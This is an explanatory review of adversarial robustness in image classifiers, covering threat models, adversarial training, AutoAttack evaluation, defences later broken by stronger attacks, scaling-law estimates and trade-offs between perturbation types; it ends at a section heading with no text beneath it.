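# Can an image classifier be made robust to all small perturbations, and do robustness findings hold for other tasks?

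## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture, stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". CIFAR-10, a standard test collection which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour photographs in 10 classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A picture is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces where they meet are its decision boundaries. The usual kind of classifier today is a neural network, which sets these boundaries by computing a score for every label and returning the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal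 numbers, called parameters, until most of the 50,000 training pictures fall in the right regions. The network's clean accuracy is the share of the other 10,000 pictures that it then labels correctly.

Clean accuracy does not measure how close each picture is to the nearest decision boundary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, first presented in 2013) altered handwritten digits and malicious PDF files step by step until neural networks and support vector machines, another widely used kind of classifier, misclassified them. Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*) found the same weakness in deep networks that classify photographs,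 and coined the term "adversarial example". Barely visible changes made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

Random noise almost never produces such changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues made a small network fail on every training image with tailored changes of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Ordinary testing is therefore a poor measure of the worst case. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

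### Norms, budgets and threat models

"Slightly" needs a measure. Write the change as a list of numbers δ₁, …, δₙ, one for each input value. Three measures of its size, or norms, are in common use:

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²);
- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.

The perturbation budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, fixed the budgets that most of the field uses: 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker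 raise or lower each value by at most 8.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can move all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, over three times the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can move a single value halfway across its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

Researchers choose ε so that no allowed change alters the true label, and how large ε can be depends on the images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, about eight times the CIFAR-10 budget. They chose this because an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily after such a change.

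The norm and budget are part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows about the model, and whether the goal is any wrong label or a particular one. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most send the model inputs and read its answers, and may know something about its training data. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a claim of robustness without a threat model is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace an image of a cat with an image of a truck.

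Limits on a perturbation's norm describe real attackers poorly. Someone hiding malware from a detector can rewrite as much of the file as they like, as long as the malware still works. Carlini and colleagues still defend the limits, because they are precise and because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. However, a model that withstands attacks within the limits may still fail against less restricted ones.

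Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. There are too many perturbations to test them all, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which puts it out of reach in practice for large cases. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that would fool the model. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, called certified accuracy.

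### Why small changes add up

A simple case shows how changes nobody can see may have a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "truck" if it is below. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each of these changes moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. But they all push the same way, and together they move it by

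3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If a coin flip decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017, about 55 times less than with the tailored change. Random noise of this kind is very unlikely to change the label of a cat picture with a score of 0.5, but the tailored change makes the classifier label it a truck.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form of the argument. For a linear classifier with n inputs, an average weight of size m and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the score can move by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. They proposed that deep networks, which are not linear overall, behave linearly enough around a given picture to show the same effect. As evidence, they altered images by taking one step of size ε in the direction that raises the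 network's error fastest, a method that should work well only if the network is close to linear nearby. At ε = 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. This is decent evidence that near-linearity is enough to cause this vulnerability, though it does not rule out other causes.

The same linear classifier would have a robust accuracy of 100% at the budget of 8/255 if every cat scored above 0.96 and every truck below −0.96, so the example does not prove that robustness is impossible. The attack succeeds when a score is closer to zero than the total shift that many small changes can produce.

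### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Let x be the original input, x′ the altered input, h the classifier, and c(x) the correct label of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers had been comparing the classifier's answer, h(x′), with three different things.

| Name | x′ counts as an adversarial example if | In words |
|---|---|---|
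| Changed prediction | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the answer differs from the classifier's earlier answer |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the answer is wrong for the altered input |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the answer is wrong for the original input |

All three definitions agree when the classifier was right about x to begin with and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and faint changes to photographs, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the definitions as almost equivalent in practice. Like the corrupted-instance definition, robust accuracy compares each answer with the label of the original picture, so it is a fair measure only while the budget is small enough that this label stays correct.

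In other settings, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits, where the true rule is "answer yes if certain bits are all 1". Suppose the true rule involves 4 bits and a learner has wrongly settled on a rule with 100. By their formulas, it takes about 50 flipped bits on average to change the learner's answer, so the learner looks very robust under the changed-prediction definition. But at most 5 flips are needed to reach an input on which it is wrong. The changed-prediction definition misses this error because the flips can change the correct answer without changing the learner's.

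A perfect classifier is another such case. It has no adversarial examples at any budget under the error-region definition, because it makes no errors, but it may have many under the other two definitions if inputs of different classes lie close together. Some of the impossibility theorems use the error-region definition, so they apply only to classifiers that already make some mistakes.

### Stability at every input is too much to ask

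A classifier is robust at one input if its answer stays the same for every change within the budget. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that no classifier can be robust at every input unless it gives the same answer to all of them. On a straight line from an input labelled "cat" to one labelled "truck", the label must change somewhere, and at that point an arbitrarily small step changes the answer. The argument also holds for whole-number pixel values, because the path between the two images can be taken in steps of one, and the usual budgets are larger than that.

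Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. That follows if the classifier must handle every point in the input space. But a boundary between classes has to run somewhere, and the points halfway between an image of a cat and one of a truck are mostly blends that no camera would record. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that anyone who claims robustness only for likely inputs must estimate which inputs are likely from a tiny sample of the space, and that unlikely inputs can still occur. This is a sound objection to absolute guarantees, but clean accuracy also depends on a distribution of inputs, and people still find it useful.

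In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) respond to the same fact by letting the classifier decline to answer in a strip along each boundary, so that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels. Ideally the strips lie only where there are no natural pictures. They also prove that if a classifier is robust at two inputs and labels them differently, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. A classifier can therefore robustly distinguish natural pictures of cats from those of trucks only if every cat picture is more than 2ε from every truck picture.

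The useful question is therefore whether a classifier exists whose robust accuracy on ordinary photographs is close to 100%. Whether training can find it is a separate question. Goodfellow and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014, noting that a network with enough units can approximate any function, but that this theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a robust function.

### Adversarial training, and what might carry over to other tasks

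The best-known attempt to find one is adversarial training: training on perturbed inputs that are searched for anew at each step to make the current model fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

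Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture drawn from the distribution D, y for its correct label, and S for the set of allowed changes. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents an attack, which finds the allowed change δ that makes the loss largest. The outer part represents training, which chooses parameters that keep this largest loss low on average.

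In practice, the attack takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves the picture back within the perturbation limit if necessary, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered picture with its original label. Training on random noise instead gives much less protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on noisy digits, their one-step attack still fooled it at least 86% of the time, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

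If the search found the exact inner maximum and the loss came out close to zero, no allowed attack would work. But Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that because the search is only approximate, training minimises something lower than the true worst-case loss, and the result carries no guarantee. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that such searches rarely miss much, but they could still miss a rare, much worse change.

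The formula applies to any task that has inputs, a loss and a set of allowed changes. Whether findings about images hold for other tasks is three separate questions, which may have different answers.

One question is whether small changes that leave the right answer the same also break models for speech, text or games. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a retrospective on the field, traces early attacks to work on spam filters that came before the work on deep image networks. Brau and colleagues mention inaudible changes to sound, and changes to pictures that shift or remove the boxes an object detector draws.

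It is harder to tell whether the defences carry over to other tasks. Adversarial training requires a set S of allowed perturbations that can be written down and searched quickly. For images, S is a simple box or ball around the original. In a PDF file, as Biggio and colleagues observe, an attacker cannot freely remove content, and adding content may change several measured features at once. A defence that works well inside a ball of pixel values may have no obvious counterpart for PDF files.

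Some findings are regularities, patterns that recur across image classifiers. For example, Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered pictures. Another regularity is attack transferability, which means that an adversarial example made against one model tends to fool another. Transferability varies a great deal even within one collection of images. Szegedy and colleagues found that, among six MNIST models, examples made against one caused error rates from 2% to 87% in another. If a speech recogniser fails under a faint hiss, it shares the weakness of image classifiers, but that failure alone gives no reason to think that a larger recogniser would resist better, or that the same hiss would fool a different one.

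## How robust are the best image classifiers?

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of 0%, while the best published networks reach about 75%. Both figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds, and how close they are to the true robust accuracy depends on how strong the attacks are.

### How AutoAttack measures robust accuracy

The standard test of robustness is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built because researchers kept publishing defences that others soon broke (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). Most of these researchers had tested their defences with projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search that adversarial training also uses. At every step, PGD moves the image the same distance along the gradient, the direction that raises the loss fastest.

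Croce and Hein identified two reasons this search can fail. First, with a fixed step size, the loss often levels off below its maximum. Second, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If that probability is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

This happened with a CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. Such attacks became far more effective when Croce and Hein divided all the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers. The full set of attacks in AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 40.22%.

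Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions of PGD. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and then continue from the best point found so far. One of them uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the network's score for the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are its highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The denominator keeps the loss unchanged when every score is multiplied by the same number, so the gradient no longer vanishes when the network is very confident. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

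The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that move the network's scores towards a wrong answer. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

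Any one of these attacks can fail badly on its own. Against a defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only to 89.48%, which by itself would have suggested that the classifier was one of the most robust ever built. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 35.82%, and the other two attacks reduced it to 0.00%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences. In all but one case, the robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight.

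AutoAttack can also give a robust accuracy close to the true value, at least where a proof makes it possible to check. For one small CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proved minimum of 32.24%.

### How stronger attacks overturned published defences

A fixed test can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence, would find. One example is k-winners-take-all, a defence in which each layer of the network keeps only its k largest signals and sets the rest to zero. This makes the network's output jump as the picture changes, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change.

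The paper that introduced the k-winners-take-all defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, mostly through Square Attack, while FAB did not fool the network on any image. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, obtained with only 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more run of a gradient attack. On a different network with the same defence, an adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

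A more recent case is at the top of the ranking. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that scores 73.71%. Other researchers then added MeanSparse, a component that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, and the score under AutoAttack rose to 75.28%. But removing these small differences also flattens the gradients that attackers use. When attackers computed gradients through a smooth stand-in for MeanSparse, a standard adaptive technique, the score fell to 73.10%.

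RobustBench lists four cases in which someone added a component to a network that was already robust, and a stronger attack later lowered the score by more than two points:

| Added component | Test | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
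| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case, the added component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under the stronger attack the network was less robust than the one it was built on. The attack on the neural ODE network, whose added block computes its output by solving a differential equation, was especially simple. Attackers made adversarial examples against the original network, and many of these examples also fooled the modified one.

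Defences that make random choices each time they classify a picture are another frequent source of inflated scores. An attacker can cancel much of the randomness by computing the gradient many times and following the average. By averaging 20 gradients per step, Croce and Hein reduced one such defence's score from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe a 2025 defence whose score fell from a reported 46.0% to 17.3% under the same kind of averaging. They note that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop while classifying, because these need more careful tests and more computation.

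Further attacks would probably not lower the leading scores sharply. On the CIFAR-10 ranking, additional attacks lowered the scores of eleven ordinary adversarially trained networks by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. Every larger drop occurred in a network with an unusual component or in a mixture of networks. The network that scored 73.71% has a conventional design, so its score is likely to be close to its true robust accuracy, although no proof guarantees accuracy near that figure.

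### The record on CIFAR-10

The main steps in the CIFAR-10 record, all at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, are:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
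| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | A vision transformer and longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

All the robust networks in the table use some form of adversarial training. Most of the progress since 2017 has come from using more data and larger networks. Data matters so much because adversarial training overfits easily. After a while, robustness on test images gets worse even though the training loss keeps falling.

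Since 2021, researchers have obtained the additional data from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. For CIFAR-10, researchers can train the generator on only the 50,000 training photographs, then train the classifier on millions of pictures it generates.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images alone, 73.56% with generated images alone, and 73.77% with the best mixture, nine parts generated to one part real.

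It is unclear why generated pictures work so well. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robustness improves as the pictures become more realistic. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the main reason, and note that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones.

The 74.97% in the last row is also from Wu and colleagues. Earlier records belonged to WideResNets, networks that slide small filters across the picture. Wu and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Their larger transformer scored 72.17% with 2,000 passes through the training data and 74.97% with 10,000. RobustBench does not list this result. In April 2026, the newest entries in its CIFAR-10 table were from 2024.

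Work from 2026 has improved the method without setting a new record. Huang and colleagues used the diffusion model to make pictures and also to guide adversarial training, by rewarding the classifier when its internal representation of an attacked picture resembled the diffusion model's representation of the original. This raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%, with a clean accuracy of 95.13%. The gain is small, but similar gains appeared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with other kinds of network. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to be about 75% in late 2026, unless a less noticed paper has reported a higher one.

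### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 photographs are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but there are 100 classes, with a tenth as many training pictures for each. At the same perturbation budget, the best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%. Wu and colleagues reached 44.07% and 82.45%, so even the best classifiers misclassify more than half of the perturbed pictures.

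ImageNet's budget of 4/255 is half as large, so its scores are not directly comparable. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% for an adversarially trained network. The leading networks on RobustBench now score about 60%. One of them, with 198 million parameters, scored 60.5% when *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested it on 1,000 photographs.

The highest ImageNet score is well above those in the ranking. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. They report a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

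Adversarial training on this scale would normally take too much computation, because each training step includes an attack. Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then finished with a short period on larger pictures with stronger attacks. In a trial with a smaller network, shrinking the pictures cut computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. Web pictures lack class labels, so the network learned to match each picture to its caption.

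### Would more computation close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate how much scale alone could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This number is lower the more closely a set of generated pictures resembles real ones in its statistics, and zero means a perfect match. The whole study took more than 230 training runs. For perfect pictures, the formula is

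$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The loss L combines errors on clean and attacked test pictures. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that a straight line converts this loss into robust accuracy quite precisely:

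robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

With an infinitely large network and infinitely many perfect pictures, L is 0.48, so the predicted plateau in robust accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

The formula also shows how slowly a network would approach it. With 100 million parameters and 100 million perfect pictures, the predicted accuracy is 73%. Increasing both tenfold gives 80%, and increasing both tenfold again gives 84%. Each of these steps takes 100 times as much computation, because the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training their own best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

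The formula works well within its range. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was larger than any of the eight used to fit the formula, and it trained on more pictures. Given its size, data and approximate picture quality, the formula predicts about 74%, and AutoAttack measured 73.71%. They also used the formula to find better settings. It implied that earlier networks were too large and had trained on too few pictures. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59%, beating a previous record-holder that was more than three times its size and had used the same amount of computation.

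The plateau is much less certain, because it lies nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula to a wider range of picture quality. It has E = 0.52, which gives a plateau of about 87% by the same conversion. The plateau also depends on picture quality, and with the best generator in the study, which had an FID of 1.65, the first formula levels off at about 84%.

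The law also describes only one family of networks and one training method. A better method could have a different plateau, so the law is evidence about the limits of the current method, but much weaker evidence about whether a robust classifier exists. Part of the predicted 10% shortfall may not be due to flaws in the classifier, since people in a small test also mislabelled many of the attacked pictures.

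*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. The attacks required no knowledge of the models and could change a picture by any amount. Many of the changes were plainly visible, such as overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style.

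On average, ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 points. Across the full range of dataset sizes, the fitted success rate falls only from about 36% to 23%. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to have more data. Careful selection of the data seemed to matter more than quantity. Attacks on the most robust model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than attacks on models trained on about 155 times as much data.

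These results are consistent with the large benefit of generated pictures on CIFAR-10, because those pictures were used for adversarial training, while most of the 36 models had only ordinary training. More data for ordinary training may help a model withstand visible changes without protecting it from small, tailored ones.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. Papers on defences usually report a network's accuracy on such pictures but not what an ordinary network would achieve. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model of any kind and then against an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

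| Test | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, because the best ordinary models often have better designs as well. It is still approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel could not find a score for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture and used a related one. Using only the exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 loss to 13.96 points and the other figures by little or nothing.

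On CIFAR-10, a loss of 7.59 points raises a network's error rate on unaltered pictures from roughly 4% to 12%. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable, but it has shrunk over time. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ ranking average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. The 2025 vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, which is not among the 186, reaches 95.76%. That is slightly better than the ordinary network RobustBench uses for comparison, although the transformer had a newer design and trained on millions of generated pictures.

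## Does robustness to one kind of small change protect against others?

The record of about 75% on CIFAR-10 applies to changes of at most 8/255 in each value. Many other changes would also look small to a viewer, such as a one-pixel shift, a slight rotation, a warmer tint or a few altered pixels. Robustness to one kind of change often gives little protection against another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% against those changes, but only 16.4% against ℓ1 changes of up to about 7.8.

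### Why different norms allow different changes

Each budget defines a region around the original picture: a cube for the ℓ∞ norm, a ball for the ℓ2 norm, and a diamond-like shape with sharp corners along every axis for the ℓ1 norm. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, uses an ℓ1 budget of 12 for the same pictures. If an attacker changes only one value, the cube allows a change of 8/255, while the ℓ1 budget allows the full range from 0 to 1, about 32 times as much. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, the ℓ1 budget allows only about 1/255 each, an eighth of what the cube allows. Neither region contains the other, so training inside the cube leaves out the changes at the diamond's corners.

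A linear classifier shows why the two kinds of robustness can pull in different directions. If its weights are w₁, …, wₙ, a change within a budget of ε can move its score by at most

- ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in the ℓ∞ norm;
- ε × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) in the ℓ2 norm;
- ε × the largest |wᵢ| in the ℓ1 norm.

The classifier should rely on a few highly informative values to resist ℓ∞ changes, since this keeps the sum of the weights small, but it should spread its weight over many values to resist ℓ1 changes.

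Tramèr and Boneh found a case of this in an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Its first layer had learned filters that give no output until a pixel's value exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker cannot switch these filters on. But an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels fully white. The network's robust accuracy was 91.1% in the ℓ∞ norm but only 12.1% in the ℓ1 norm, about the same as for an ordinary network. In the ℓ2 norm it was 11.3%, although PGD alone gave 78.1%. The filters have a gradient of zero below the threshold, so PGD had no information about which pixels to brighten, and attacks that use no gradients reduced accuracy much further.

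An ℓ1 attack can succeed without large changes to single values, however. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and also capped the change to each value. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 8/255 lowered an attack's success rate only from 96.91% to 93.02%. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary network and image collection, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more. Ordinary networks are vulnerable even where the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ regions overlap, so the differences between the regions matter mainly once training has protected a network within one of them.

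Many other small changes lie far outside all these regions. Shifting a picture by one pixel can turn black to white along every sharp edge. A tint may raise the red value of every pixel by 20/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture, but an attacker who controls it can change 75 values across their full range. The Euclidean length of that change can reach 8.7, while the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

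### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can be robust to two kinds of change at once. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of one strong value and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

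Each weak value is mostly noise, but its average leans slightly towards the label. Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2, so that η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. Changing every value by 0.04 does not affect it, but an ℓ1 change of 2 can turn x₀ from 1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the weak values is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ1 change of 2 barely affects it, because the sum is typically around 200 in size. But shifting every weak value by 0.04 away from the label makes their averages lean the wrong way, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

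Combining the two classifiers does not help. Suppose one attacker shifts all the weak values by 2η against the label, and another reverses the sign of x₀. After the first attack, an input of class +1 has a strong value typical of +1 and weak values typical of −1. After the second attack, an input of class −1 has exactly the same distribution. The correct labels are opposite, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks always add up to 100%. Their average is 50%, no better than always answering +1.

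A similar theorem covers ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. If an attacker can move the strong value to any of N positions among the weak ones, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

The ℓ1 proof depends on small changes making opposite classes indistinguishable. A slightly altered photo of a cat, for example, would have to be identical to a slightly altered photo of a truck, which seems very unlikely at the usual perturbation sizes. Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions like the one in the proof are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They suggest that current networks rely on superficial patterns that behave like the values in the proof's example.

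The conflict in their CIFAR-10 experiments was much milder than in the theorem. The table shows robust accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. The last column counts a picture only if the network withstands both kinds of attack.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against ℓ1 changes | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
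| Against both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A network trained against perturbations in both norms scored about four or five points lower in each norm than the network trained for that norm alone. The jointly trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures, so the difficulty was generalising to new ones.

Rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels gave similar results. When attackers could choose between these and ℓ∞ changes, the ℓ∞-trained network had an accuracy of 8.7%, while a network trained against both had 65.7%. The second network's accuracy fell to 56.0% when attackers could combine a smaller rotation or shift with weaker ℓ∞ noise on the same picture. Robustness to two kinds of change separately therefore does not guarantee robustness to a mixture of them.

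### Attacks that were not part of the training

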